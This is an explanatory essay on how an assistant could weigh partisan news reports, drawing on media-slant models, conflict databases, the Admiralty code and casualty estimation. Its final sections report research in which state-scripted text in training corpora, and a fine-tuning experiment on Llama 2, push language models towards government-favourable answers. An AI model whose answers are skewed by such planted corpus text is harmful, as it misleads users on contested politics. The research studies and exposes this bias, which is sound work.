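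When readers disagree, two newspapers split the market and become more extreme than their readers. Suppose readers' beliefs are spread evenly from −1 to 1 and the data are 0. With *w* at one half, a single newspaper would report 0. Two competing newspapers would slant towards −1.5 and 1.5 and report −0.75 and 0.75. They move apart because newspapers that differ more can charge higher prices.

This is bad for someone who reads only one newspaper but good for someone who reads both. Mullainathan and Shleifer assume that newspapers slant by leaving facts out. If one omits facts that favour the government and the other omits facts that hurt it, a reader who compares them recovers every fact, as with the ten clues about the square. If both slant the same way, the reader learns no more from the two than from the less slanted one alone.

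The assumptions are demanding, since both newspapers must start with the same facts and neither may invent any. The result weakens if one newspaper only sometimes reports the facts that the other omits. It is also unclear how strongly readers want slant. Gallup/Knight Foundation (2021) tracked what Americans read on an experimental news platform. Of every 100 articles a typical partisan opened, 36 came from sympathetic sources, 33 from neutral ones and 31 from adversarial ones, even when the platform showed the source's name. People may behave differently when they choose a newspaper to pay for, but these figures suggest a mild preference for sympathetic sources.

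An outlet's interests depend on whether its slant comes from its readers or its owner. A newspaper that slants its coverage to please readers would be reluctant to embarrass them, but might be quite willing to embarrass the government. An assistant that knew only that the newspaper was "pro-government" could mistake an ordinary report that embarrassed the government for an admission against the newspaper's interests.

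### Do people discount predictable sources?

There is good evidence that American newspaper readers do something like this calculation. In *Media Bias and Influence*, Chiang and Knight (2009) studied newspaper endorsements in the 2000 and 2004 presidential elections. Using daily surveys of about 32,000 people, they compared readers interviewed before their newspaper's endorsement with readers interviewed after it.

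The researchers first estimated how likely each newspaper was to endorse the Democrat, based on its owner and on how its readers had planned to vote. They then checked whether unexpected endorsements influenced more readers. Brown University's account of the published study (2011) gives the predictions for two surprising endorsements, and the table also includes two predictable ones.

| Newspaper, 2000 | Predicted chance of endorsing Gore | Endorsed | Readers who switched to the endorsed candidate |
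|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 90% | Gore | less than 1% |
| *Dallas Morning News* | 17% | Bush | less than 1% |
| *Chicago Sun-Times* | 58% | Bush | about 3% |
| *Denver Post* | 35% | Gore | about 3% |

In Chiang and Knight's model, a newspaper endorses the Democrat if its private information about the candidates passes a threshold, and a left-leaning newspaper has a low threshold. Readers learn only that the information passed. The endorsement's credibility is the height of the bell curve at the threshold divided by the chance of passing it. It is about 0.2 for the *New York Times* and about 1.1 for the *Denver Post*, so the *Denver Post*'s endorsement should have been more than five times as persuasive.

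When Chiang and Knight treated all endorsements as equally credible, the average effect was small and statistically insignificant. When they included both an endorsement's credibility and the fact that it was made, only credibility mattered. The result held among moderate voters, which counts against the explanation that partisan newspapers have fewer readers left to persuade. It was weaker in some other checks, and was significant only at the 90% level once they allowed for a separate time trend among each newspaper's readers.

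These readers knew their newspapers well and were judging a recommendation, not a report of an event. A user asking about a foreign country usually doesn't know which way its newspapers lean, so the assistant would have to know.

### How an admission can mislead

The most basic error is to misidentify the source. Yemen has two news agencies called SABA, one run by the Houthis and the other by the rival government. A SABA report that Houthi forces shelled a market is an admission if it comes from the Houthi agency and an ordinary accusation if it comes from the government's. Even a small chance of confusion matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the apparent admission by State Television really came from an opposition outlet posing as it. The probability of seeing it is then 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.27 if the police fired first and 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.069 if they did not. The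 ratio of the two probabilities, which would be 20 if the source were certain, falls to about 4.

Hidden control causes the same problem. If an outlet's owner has secretly changed sides, readers can mistake an attack on the old side for an admission. In the model of competing lobbies described earlier, Alonso and Padró i Miquel find that readers would learn at least as much, and sometimes more, if they knew who was behind each item.

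An assistant can also misjudge an outlet's interests, because people within a government can have different interests. If the interior minister and the president are rivals, the president's allies at State Television may be happy to blame the minister's police. Their report would look like an admission by the government but would serve the people who published it.

Outlets may concede small points to gain trust for larger lies. Alonso and Padró i Miquel cite a 1985 model by Sobel in which a biased source can keep up a reputation for honesty. Suppose a user thinks State Television is 50% likely to be honest, and it then reports that a traffic officer took bribes. If a propaganda station would never report that, the user should now be certain that State Television is honest. If a propaganda station would report it 80% of the time to seem honest, the user's estimate should rise only from 50%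 to 56%.

A small admission can also distract from a larger charge. State Television might report that one officer panicked and fired, to stop people asking whether the minister gave an order. The report is worse for the government than a denial, but better than the story viewers might otherwise believe. Mullainathan and Shleifer give a similar example, in which a politician announces that a Chinese spy has been caught at an American nuclear laboratory. The announcement can turn the discussion to Chinese espionage and away from the incompetence of the department in charge. An assistant should therefore treat State Television's admission as evidence that an officer fired, but not as evidence that nobody ordered it.

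Rivals can share an interest too. If State Television and Opposition TV both blame snipers from a neighbouring country, their agreement is not strong evidence, even though they rarely agree. The story clears both the police and the demonstrators, so both outlets might have published it whether or not it was true. The agreement of rivals is strong evidence only when at least one of them would have preferred to deny the claim. Rivals can also share an interest in staying silent, as in the earlier example of a bribe that members of both parties took, so their silence is weak evidence that nothing happened.

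Supporters of the interests view can reply that most of these are mistakes about what the outlets want, and that better information would correct them. They are right, but the assistant then has to know a country's politics in some detail and keep up as outlets adapt. For example, if assistants began to treat every admission as close to proof, owners would have more reason to stage admissions.

### Where the probabilities come from

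Nobody has measured how often State Television falsely blames the police. The strength of its admission depends almost entirely on that number.

| Chance that State Television would concede if the police had not fired first | Ratio of the admission | Probability after the accusation and the admission |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 200 | 99.7% |
| 1% | 20 | 97% |
| 5% | 4 | 86% |
| 10% | 2 | 75% |

An assistant can estimate these numbers from past events where the truth became known from another source. But false admissions are so rare that it might find none in hundreds of cases, and if it finds none in 100 innocent cases, the true rate could still be 1% or 2%.

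Rough numbers are often enough, which partly answers the objection. If the chance of a false admission is at most 5%, the user should be at least 86% confident that the admission is true. If the likelihood ratio of Opposition TV's accusation is between 1.1 and 2, the accusation alone moves a user from even odds to between 52% and 67%. An assistant that couldn't defend any exact figure could still say that the accusation is weak evidence and the admission is fairly strong. It should not say "97%", because that would suggest somebody had measured the inputs.

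The assistant also has to consider what an outlet could have known. An admission from a state newspaper in another city, whose reporter wasn't at the square and gives no source, may be a mistake or a rumour. A strongly biased outlet with a camera at the square can be more useful than a less biased one without a camera. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) studies this trade-off for a leader with two advisers, one politically aligned and the other more biased but better informed. In the model, the leader sometimes drops the aligned adviser to keep the better-informed one truthful, but turns away from the better-informed one if the bias grows too large.

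### Why readers may never agree on whom to trust

People may not come to agree about an outlet's bias, even after following it for years. Suppose two users have watched State Television for years, and it has blamed the crowd in 95% of clashes. One user thinks the station is honest and crowds start 95% of clashes. The other thinks the station would blame the crowd 95% of the time whoever started them. Both theories predict exactly what the users have seen, so another thousand broadcasts would leave each user as convinced as before.

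In *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) prove a stronger result. If two people know exactly how reports depend on the truth, and see the same endless series of reports, they will eventually agree however different their starting views were. But if they are even slightly unsure about this dependence, they may disagree forever, even when each is almost certain of learning the truth.

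Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate why more evidence doesn't always settle a question. Traces of nuclear material at three sites in a country would look like proof of a secret weapons programme. Traces in every building would suggest that the detector was faulty. Similarly, a user who heard State Television admit a new police crime every night might start to doubt that the government still ran the station.

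The disagreement depends on how much probability people give to very unusual explanations, and under some common assumptions, such as a normal distribution, it disappears as the uncertainty shrinks. Acemoglu and colleagues also show that when the uncertainty is small, people's views come close together for a long time before they drift apart. An assistant answering one question about one shooting may never reach the point where views drift apart.

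Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, identify a more immediate problem. In their model, people judge outlets by how well the reports match their own reasoning, which they wrongly assume to be unbiased. Let *α* be an outlet's accuracy, measured as the correlation between its reports and the truth, and *β* its correlation with one side's position. Let *a* and *b* be the same two measures for the reader's own reasoning. In the simplest version, the reader comes to believe that the outlet's accuracy is

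*α* + (*b* / *a*) × *β*.

If the reader's reasoning is only weakly related to the truth, *a* is small, and dividing by *a* turns a small bias into a large error. In the following example, *a* = 0.1, and *b* is 0.05 for a reader who leans towards the government and −0.05 for one who leans towards the opposition.

| Outlet | True accuracy | Accuracy according to the pro-government reader | Accuracy according to the pro-opposition reader |
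|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral outlet (*β* = 0) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| State Television (*β* = 0.9) | 0.30 | 0.75 | −0.15 |
| Opposition TV (*β* = −0.9) | 0.30 | −0.15 | 0.75 |

Each reader trusts their own side's outlet more than a neutral one that is over twice as accurate, and thinks the other side's outlet is worse than useless. Reading both sides may not help, since Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang find that the gap in trust can be just as large among people who see every outlet as among people who see only friendly ones. Disagreement generally stays small if everyone follows the same unbiased source, but this country has none. A model that judged outlets by how well they fitted what it had learned in training could make the same mistake, and would then pass it on to all its users.

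Admissions help with some of this, because people who disagree about an outlet can still agree about what its admission means. Suppose one user trusts State Television and thinks it would admit that the police fired first with probability 0.9 if they did and 0.01 if they did not. Another user distrusts it and puts these probabilities at 0.05 and 0.001. Both start at even odds that the police fired first.

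| | User who trusts State Television | User who distrusts it |
|---|---|---|
| After a denial | 9% | 49% |
| After an admission | 99% | 98% |

They remain forty points apart after the denial but almost agree after the admission. An assistant reporting the admission could explain why it carries weight: "State Television, which is controlled by the government and had blamed the crowd, now reports that a police officer fired first." A user who thinks the president's allies planted the story to get rid of the minister can still reject the conclusion and see which assumption they are rejecting.

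## The view that claims should be checked against records, not outlets

Suppose Opposition TV airs a phone video of a police officer firing a rifle in front of a clock tower. On the records view, an assistant should check whether the video was filmed at the claimed place and time, rather than discount it because the opposition gains from it, as the interests view recommends. The assistant can check the clock tower and the shadows, which would look the same if State Television had aired the video.

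The assistant would first split the dispute into claims narrow enough to check against records, such as documents, footage, satellite images or the names of the dead.

| Claim about the square | Traces it might leave | Who probably has them |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve people died | Morgue register, graves, names | Hospital, families |
| The police fired from the north side | Videos, bullet marks, wounds | Bystanders, doctors |
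| A demonstrator had a gun | The gun, cartridge cases | Police |
| The minister ordered the shooting | Written order, radio log | Ministry |

Conflict monitors, who log battles and protests, already work like this every day, as do casualty recorders, open-source investigators and intelligence analysts. They have little except partisan reports to go on, so they have developed rules for which details to take from a biased report and which to leave out.

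### Recording a war from both armies' reports

ACLED (Armed Conflict Location & Event Data) is an organisation that records political violence and protest around the world. Each record covers one event at one place on one day. Researchers enter who was involved, what kind of violence it was, how many deaths sources reported, and which sources they used.

Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, ACLED relied on daily reports from the Ukrainian military and two Russian-backed militias, each listing attacks on its own positions. It also used daily reports from international monitors, the nearest thing to a neutral reference, but the monitors stopped publishing them the day before the invasion. ACLED now uses reports from both defence ministries, Ukrainian news media, human rights groups and others.

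The armies generally leave their own fire out of their daily reports. If each side reports that the other fired at the same place on the same day, ACLED records a single armed clash, which neither side described. This assumes the two attacks were part of one exchange, though they could have been hours apart, and the record doesn't show who fired first.

ACLED also trusts some parts of a report more than others. It considers the Russian defence ministry generally reliable on whether an engagement took place, but not on how many Ukrainian soldiers died in it. If the ministry claims more than ten deaths and no other source supports the figure, ACLED keeps the event and records ten deaths. An ACLED research director describes cutting claims of 150 or 300 deaths to ten to avoid creating false trends. The description appears in *ACLED reveals how Russia lies about Ukrainian army losses*, an article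 from Euromaidan Press, a Ukrainian outlet that is itself partisan.

ACLED has no matching cap for Ukraine, because it hasn't found similar exaggeration in Ukrainian claims about specific events. Ukraine may be more honest, but Euromaidan Press adds that Ukrainian claims are also easier to verify, because independent media work in the territory Ukraine controls. A side that lets reporters in will have more of its true claims confirmed, so access could explain some of the gap in apparent reliability.

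Many death tolls are vague or disputed. According to ACLED's *Fatalities* (2023), researchers enter "dozens" as 12 and "hundreds" as 100. They enter an unknown number of deaths as 3 or 10, depending on the scale of the event. "Casualties" is entered as 0, since the word may mean only injuries. When reports conflict, they use the lowest estimate and try to note the dispute.

This rule prevents exaggeration, but a government could lower the recorded toll by announcing a small number. If State Television reported 3 deaths in the square and Opposition TV reported 40, ACLED would normally record 3. ACLED accepts that it may undercount, doesn't independently verify deaths, and calls fatality figures the most biased and least accurate part of any conflict report. An assistant that quotes such a figure should include the note about the dispute.

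The ACLED database wouldn't show who fired first. It has one code for excessive force against peaceful protesters and another for violent demonstrations, and the second doesn't indicate who started the violence.

ACLED tests a source separately for each place it covers, much as Wikipedia's editors do for each subject. According to ACLED's *Sourcing* (2023), researchers use Islamic State's Telegram reports about Iraq but not about Burkina Faso, where the group has little presence. Armed groups are sometimes the most regular source on small fights in remote areas. Researchers check the groups' claims about large attacks against other sources, which should have noticed them too.

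ACLED also warns that adding sources can make data worse by amplifying the biases they share. New sources can also change the totals. ACLED (2024) added more than 8,000 events to its Ukraine data after taking in further Ukrainian military reports and the channel WarGonzo. ACLED's *Data Update* (2025) describes about 1,110 more, from sources including the Russian news agency TASS. ACLED codes earlier months from each new source, because otherwise the war would seem to have intensified when the source was added. An assistant that compared this month's search results with last year's would have no such correction for changes in sources.

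Some databases keep disagreements between sources visible. *VIINA 2.0*, which draws on Ukrainian and Russian news about the same war, has separate columns for what different sources indicate about who controls each town, so someone who distrusts one source can ignore its column.

### Grading the source and the claim

Intelligence analysts can accept one part of a report and doubt another by using the Admiralty code, which gives each item a letter for the source and a number for the information. British naval intelligence developed the code during the Second World War, and NATO forces still use some form of it.

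| Source | Information |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: other sources confirm it |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: no basis for judging | 6: no basis for judging |

Suppose a defence ministry with a poor record announces that its artillery hit a village and killed 300 soldiers. An analyst might grade the strike D2, because the village is on the front line and residents heard explosions, but the death toll D5, because only 40 soldiers were stationed there. With only a single reliability score for the ministry, the analyst would have rated both claims the same.

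The code doesn't record a source's interests. State Television's accusation against the crowd and its admission about the police would get the same letter, so the analyst has to use the number to reflect the difference. The reliability of a grade of 1 also depends on how well the analyst has checked for copying. People tend to give matching grades, such as B2 or D4, which suggests that the source's reputation is influencing their judgement of the information. An assistant could easily do the same if it saw the outlet's name first, so one precaution would be to grade the claim from its evidence before looking up who published it.

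### Checking a video

Open-source investigators work from material that anyone can view. With the video of the police officer, they would first search for earlier copies, because old footage from another country often resurfaces after a shooting. They would then geolocate it by matching the clock tower, the roofs behind it and a shop sign to satellite images and older photographs until only one spot fits.

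Shadows help establish the time of day. If a lamp post 6 metres tall casts a shadow 6 metres long, the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon. On a given date the sun reaches that height over the square at most twice, once in the morning and once in the afternoon, and the direction of the shadow shows which.

The sound may show where a shot came from. A rifle bullet travels faster than sound, so a phone close to its path picks up the crack of the bullet and then the bang of the gun. The distance to the gun is roughly

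distance = delay / (1 / speed of sound − 1 / speed of bullet).

With sound at 340 metres per second, a bullet averaging 800, and a delay of a quarter of a second, the gun was about 150 metres away. If the police line was 150 metres from the phone and the nearest demonstrators were 20 metres away, the shot probably didn't come from those demonstrators. (A slower bullet would put the gun somewhat farther away, so investigators would want to know the type of rifle.)

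None of this requires trusting Opposition TV, but the station chose where the clip begins. A genuine video of an officer firing at 4:10 doesn't show whether someone in the crowd fired at 4:09. State Television might have a clip that begins two minutes earlier, shows a man with a pistol, and stops before the officer shoots. If both clips caught the same chime of the clock, investigators can line them up and see the whole sequence, including what each station cut.

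### What news reports miss

Conflict researchers have measured how far news coverage departs from events, and have found that foreign newspapers are a poor substitute for a neutral reference. In *Filtering revolution*, Baum and Zhukov (2015) studied the 2011 uprising in Libya against Muammar Gaddafi. They collected 213,406 articles that mentioned Libya from 2,252 newspapers in 113 countries, and compiled a separate list of 1,510 events from news agencies and broadcasters. They estimated how a newspaper's chance of running a story about Libya changed after different kinds of events.

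| Increase on the previous day | Newspapers in non-democracies | Newspapers in democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Protests, from 0 to 3 | −45% | no significant change |
| Civilians killed or wounded by rebels, from 0 to 18 | +131% | no significant change |
| Civilians killed or wounded by the government, from 0 to 130 | no significant change | +8% |

Baum and Zhukov attribute this to incentives. Authoritarian governments have reason to make a foreign revolt look dangerous and protest look pointless, while newspapers in democracies want drama and change, which favours the rebels. The researchers also checked whether NATO's intervention against Gaddafi explained the pattern among democracies, and found little sign that it did.

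The study measured only whether a newspaper ran any story on Libya on a given day, so it can't show how the newspapers described an event. Its list of events also came from the news, so killings nobody reported are missing from both sides of the comparison.

Military records avoid that problem. In *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data*, Weidmann (2015) compared an American and allied log of almost all insurgent attacks in Afghanistan with international news reports. Attacks in areas with mobile phone coverage were more likely to be reported. Someone using only news reports would have concluded that phones increase violence, but the military log shows no such effect.

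In a separate comparison, which he described on the political science site Good Authority, Weidmann matched 1,077 deadly events from 2008 and 2009 across news reports and the military log. News reports placed only about half of the events within 15 kilometres of the location in the log. Casualty counts agreed in about half of the cases, but the media didn't systematically exaggerate or understate them. An assistant could therefore put some trust in a typical press casualty figure from that war while doubting the reported location.

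The log belonged to one of the armies fighting the war, so it was a partisan record. Weidmann argues for using it because soldiers took locations from GPS and did not write the log for the public. He expects errors in how they classified the dead, as civilians or insurgents, so he relies on the total number of deaths. This is more careful than accepting or rejecting the whole log.

The problem extends beyond Afghanistan. *News Media Reporting Patterns and our Biased Understanding of Global Unrest* (Shaver, 2022) compared news-based data with administrative records from five countries. What the news missed depended on the weapon, the target, the perpetrator and the intensity of the violence. Several results in leading journals also did not appear when the analysis used media-based data.

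### Estimating a total from incomplete lists

Suppose the clashes spread beyond the square and go on for months. The opposition publishes a list of 400 dead and the government publishes a list of 300, with 120 names on both. Together they name 580 people, and the overlap can help us estimate how many deaths are missing from both lists.

Of the government's 300 names, 120 are on the opposition's list, or 40%. If the opposition found 40% of all the dead, its 400 names imply a total of 400 / 0.4 = 1,000. HRDAG's *Multiple Systems Estimation*, a guide from a non-profit group of human rights statisticians, gives the general formula:

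*N* = *A* × *B* / *M*,

where *A* and *B* are the lengths of the lists and *M* is the number of shared names. Biologists have long used it to estimate how many fish there are from how many tagged ones they catch again.

With two lists, the formula needs four assumptions. The set of dead people must not change while the recorders work, and analysts must match names correctly. If different spellings hid 20 of the 120 matches, the estimate would rise to 1,200. Everyone must also have the same chance of appearing on a given list, and being on one list must not affect the chance of being on the other.

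Partisan lists usually break the last two assumptions. If each side records mainly its own dead, the lists might share only 60 names, and the formula gives 400 × 300 / 60 = 2,000. An assistant that used it would report double the true toll, even though every name on both lists was genuine. If the two sides copied names from each other, the overlap would be too large and the estimate too low.

One remedy is to make a separate estimate for each group. In the next table, 500 people died on each side.

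| Whose dead | Opposition's list | Government's list | On both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition's | 350 | 50 | 35 | 500 |
| Government's | 50 | 250 | 25 | 500 |
| Everyone together | 400 | 300 | 60 | 2,000 |

Splitting the dead by side gives the right total of 1,000 from the same two lists. HRDAG did something similar for Peru's civil war, splitting deaths by region and by whether state forces or Shining Path insurgents were responsible, because people were less likely to report killings by the insurgents. But analysts can do this only if they know which group each victim belongs to, and a bystander may belong to neither.

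A third list helps even without that information. Suppose a church sympathetic to the opposition records 80% of the opposition's dead and 20% of the government's. The names then fall into these groups:

| | On both sides' lists | Opposition's list only | Government's list only | On neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the church's list | 33 | 257 | 57 | 153 |
| Not on the church's list | 27 | 83 | 183 | ? |

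The top row shows how the two partisan lists are related among the people the church knows about. The product of the outer numbers divided by the product of the inner ones is (33 × 153) / (257 × 57), or about 0.34. This ratio would be about 1 if the lists were independent, so the low value means that people on one list are less likely to be on the other. If the same ratio holds in the bottom row, about 194 people are missing from all three lists. Adding the 793 known names gives 987, close to the true total of 1,000, even though all three lists are biased.

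HRDAG does this by fitting regression models to the seven known counts. The models allow different pairs of lists to depend on each other, and HRDAG keeps the one that best balances fit and simplicity. The assumption that the ratio carries over can still be wrong, and no model can account for people who had no chance of appearing on any list. If soldiers had secretly buried another 200 people and frightened their families into silence, the estimate would still be 987.

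Kosovo is the best-known test. In 2002, analysts used 4,400 documented deaths to estimate that 10,356 Kosovar Albanians had died in the violence between March and June 1999, with a likely range of about 9,000 to 12,100. Lawyers for Serbian officials on trial for war crimes called the estimate unscientific. By 2011, after more than a decade of collecting names, a humanitarian organisation had documented about 14,000 deaths and disappearances for 1998 and 1999, most of them in the same four months. HRDAG regards this as confirmation of the estimate. The check is approximate because the later count covers a longer period and includes some soldiers, but it shows that the 4,400 documented deaths were far from complete.

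### When the records are controlled, forged or missing

The people who keep records can have a side too. A hospital director under pressure may enter a gunshot death as heart failure, and the police may add a pistol to the evidence. An assistant therefore has to ask who made a record and why. It also has to ask, as it would of an outlet's report, how likely the record would be to exist if the claim were false. A ward's admission book from the evening of a shooting is usually better evidence than a summary the health ministry released a week later, because the nurse filling in the book had less reason to think about the news.

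Official records of civilian deaths also depend on what a government expects others to find out. In *Strategic Reporting*, Gibilisco and Steinberg model why a government would acknowledge killing civilians when doing so reduces its support and an NGO may investigate. If a government closed the country to investigators, a low official toll the following year might reflect less disclosure rather than fewer deaths.

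Forgery is a growing problem because software can now produce a convincing letterhead or video in minutes. An assistant should give little weight to how authentic a document looks and more to details it can match elsewhere. For example, a leaked order to open fire might name a unit that satellite images had already shown parked behind the ministry. If nobody had published that location, a forger would have had trouble knowing the unit was there. When officials call footage fake, the assistant should look for specific evidence to support the claim, such as a shadow that falls the wrong way.

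Many claims can't be checked against any record. A minister can give an order in a corridor, and no camera shows whether an officer fired out of panic or on purpose. Records leave such questions open, but an admission from the minister's own allies might still make it more likely that the minister gave the order. The two views work better together. An assistant can use records to check where and when people died, and consider sources' interests when judging claims about what someone said in private.

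An assistant is also limited because it can often reach only what is online. A human investigator can phone the hospital, count new graves or buy a satellite image. The assistant may have only a minute and a search engine, so it may help most by telling the user which record would settle the question, such as the police armoury's log of ammunition issued that day.

The records available online may also favour one side. The police have the cartridge cases and the ministry has the radio log, while most of the videos come from demonstrators' phones. If only the demonstrators upload their records, an assistant could confirm that every item it finds is genuine and still see only the shots fired towards the crowd.

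## Whether all sides are present in the text that models learn from and search

The news that an assistant can find online may favour one side, just as the records can. An assistant can't rank, quote, discount or check an account that nobody has put online or that its search system never fetches. All four views therefore depend on each side being present in the text and on the model not leaning towards one side before it reads any articles. Researchers have tested both conditions, mostly in studies about China, and often found that they don't hold.

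### Government scripts in a training corpus

Waight, Yang and colleagues ran six studies for *State media control influences large language models*, which *Nature* published in May 2026. They began with about 730,000 Chinese news articles whose wording the state had coordinated. Most appeared in newspapers and followed a script from the central government. The rest came from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches users Xi Jinping's political thought.

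They then looked for the same wording in CulturaX, an open training corpus with 189 million Chinese-language web documents. Two documents matched if they shared enough five-word sequences. Suppose an article has 400 different sequences, a web page has 900, and 120 appear in both. Their similarity is 120 / √(400 × 900) = 0.2, which just reaches the cut-off.

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%. Pages about soccer and the weather matched at roughly the average rate. The matches outnumbered pages from Chinese-language Wikipedia by about 41 to 1, but that ratio compares copies on any website with pages from only one. Including copies of Wikipedia's text on other sites lowered the ratio to 12 to 1.

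Only 12% of the matches came from a known government or news site. Removing all those sites from the corpus would still leave about 2.7 million matching documents. This is a problem for the ranking view, because a personal web page that repeats a government script may have no outlet to grade.

AI companies rarely publish their training corpora, so Waight and colleagues tested whether commercial models had memorized text from the state-coordinated articles. They took 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the articles and gave five models the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. The models had therefore probably seen the phrases in training, but the test didn't measure whether the phrases changed their answers.

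### What the added text does to a model

To find out, the researchers further trained copies of Llama 2 13B, a small open model whose original training data included very little Chinese. They trained one copy on government-scripted news, another on state-controlled news on similar topics that the government had not scripted, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. They then asked each copy 144 questions about Chinese politics. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answer was more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but by less.

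| Extra training (64,000 examples) | Answer to "Is China an autocracy?" |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, power lies with the central government |
| Ordinary web pages | Yes, the Communist Party leads the government |
| Unscripted state-controlled news | No, the system is a hybrid |
| Government-scripted news | No, China is a democracy |

This is the only one of the six studies in which researchers changed a model's training text, so it is the best evidence that state-scripted text causes favourable answers. But they trained the model on the scripted articles last, and later text tends to affect a model more than earlier text. We don't know how large the effect would be if the same articles were scattered through the trillions of words used to train a commercial model.

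The effect was strongest when the researchers asked in Chinese. It also appeared in Japanese and, more weakly, in Korean, which share some written characters with Chinese. If commercial models learned from the same kind of text, they should therefore be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English.

### The same question in two languages

GPT-3.5 answered questions about China more favourably when asked in Chinese than when asked in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of its answers, one to a question in Chinese and the other to the same question in English, which the researchers had translated so that the assistants couldn't tell them apart. On questions about China, the assistants judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable 75.3% of the time. On other questions they did so 52.8% of the time, which is about chance. When language models judged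 the pairs, the figures for China were 68.8% for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Questions that real users had asked about Xi Jinping and the Communist Party gave similar results.

These percentages measure how often one answer was more favourable, not by how much, and they don't show that the English answer was more accurate. The researchers changed only the language of the question, so the language caused the difference. The state's role is an inference, because people writing in Chinese might be more favourable to China than people writing in English even without government scripts.

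The sixth study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its official language. The less free a country's press, the more the models' answers in its language favoured its government compared with their answers in English. For the countries with the freest press, the local-language answers differed little from the English ones or were slightly more critical. The pattern held when the researchers used Spanish or Chinese for the comparison instead of English. This evidence is correlational, and countries without a free press also differ from others in ways that could affect what people write about their leaders.

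The researchers ran most of these tests in 2024 and early 2025 on models that companies have since replaced, so they repeated them on newer ones. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the team's account for general readers in Good Authority, reports that the findings held for the newer models, including GPT-5.5 in 38 countries. The newer models also completed the memorised phrases much more often than the older ones. The team has no evidence that any government set out to influence the models.

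Other researchers have found a similar gap for Chinese. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) covers nine models from China and elsewhere. All nine adopted the Chinese state's framing more often when asked in Chinese, by 3.2 to 26.3 percentage points.

The direction is less predictable in other languages. In *The Shibboleth Effect* (2026), Llama 4 tended to give more coercive strategic advice in Turkish than in English, while Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to give more cooperative advice. Changing the language doesn't always change the answer. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), researchers asked models about Swiss popular votes in the country's four national languages. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four on 97.9% of the votes and Claude on 93.8%, but Mistral did so on only 50.0%. These results are compatible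 with those for China, because no single government controls what people publish in German or French, and a yes-or-no answer can't show a change of tone.

### Which publishers let crawlers in

Whether a side is present in a corpus also depends on whether its outlets let AI companies collect their pages. Li and colleagues, who used the State Media Monitor's grades, took 118 million state-media articles from FineWeb, a family of open training corpora. The controlled share of English state-media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, mostly in two jumps.

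In 2016 the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled, while the number from independent ones held steady. The second jump, which began in 2024, came from a several-fold drop in pages from independent outlets. Li and colleagues attribute this drop to publishers blocking the crawlers that collect web text. If a crawl has 70 pages from controlled outlets and 30 from independent ones, losing 25 of the independent pages raises the controlled share from 70% to 93%, even with no new pages from controlled outlets.

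*Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) supports that explanation. It examines robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the crawlers it doesn't want. Among sites that had such a file, 60.0% of reputable news sites barred at least one AI crawler completely, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. The reputable sites added more restrictions between 2023 and 2025, while the misinformation sites barely changed theirs. A newspaper that lives on subscriptions has good reason to keep its articles from AI companies. A state outlet usually wants as many readers as possible and doesn't need them to pay. (Some sites bar crawlers that collect training text but admit those that fetch pages for search, so an outlet can be missing from one corpus and present in the other.)

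State media of all kinds made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, so the rise to 93% took place within a very small part of the web. But most web pages have nothing to do with politics. Among pages that do, state media's share can be much larger, as the Chinese figures show. Its share is also much larger in some other languages.

| Language | Share of all pages that come from state media | Share of those pages from controlled outlets |
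|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Turkmen | 8.3% | 62.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Georgian | 3.3% | 100% |
| Chinese | 0.2% | 74.8% |

The figure for Chinese is much lower than the 1.64% in CulturaX because Li and colleagues counted only pages on the outlets' own websites, not copies on other sites. The other figures probably understate the spread of state-written text for the same reason.

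A large controlled share doesn't necessarily mean that one government dominates. Because the 2025 grades also cover American-funded broadcasters such as Radio Free Asia, some of the "controlled" Uyghur and Belarusian text may come from critics of Beijing and Minsk. Most of the Hausa pages probably come from foreign public broadcasters, since Nigeria, where most Hausa speakers live, contributes only 323 pages in all languages other than English.

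### Searching state media about disputed territory

Li and colleagues also tested how retrieving state media affects a model's answers. They used 720 questions about 251 disputed territories, each asking which claimant a territory belongs to. They asked in English and in the claimants' languages, so the questions about Crimea were in English, Russian and Ukrainian. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Command-R and Llama 3.1 8B.

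The models answered either without search, with Wikipedia articles, or with state-media articles. The state-media articles were either in English, for foreign readers, or in the country's own language. In one arrangement, a question in Russian retrieved articles only from Russian outlets, while in the other it retrieved articles from every claimant's outlets.

To measure bias, the researchers took Wikipedia's answer as correct and compared languages:

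bias = (*C* − *N*) / *N*,

where *C* is how often answers in the language of the country that controls the territory agree with Wikipedia, and *N* is how often answers in the other claimants' languages do. If *C* is 80% and *N* is 40%, the bias is 100%.

The bias was largest, exceeding 100% for Llama and Command-R, when the articles retrieved for each question were only English-language ones from the country whose language the question was in. English articles made the answers diverge more than articles in the country's own language did. Governments may slant their English articles more heavily, or models may adopt a position more readily when they read it in English. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

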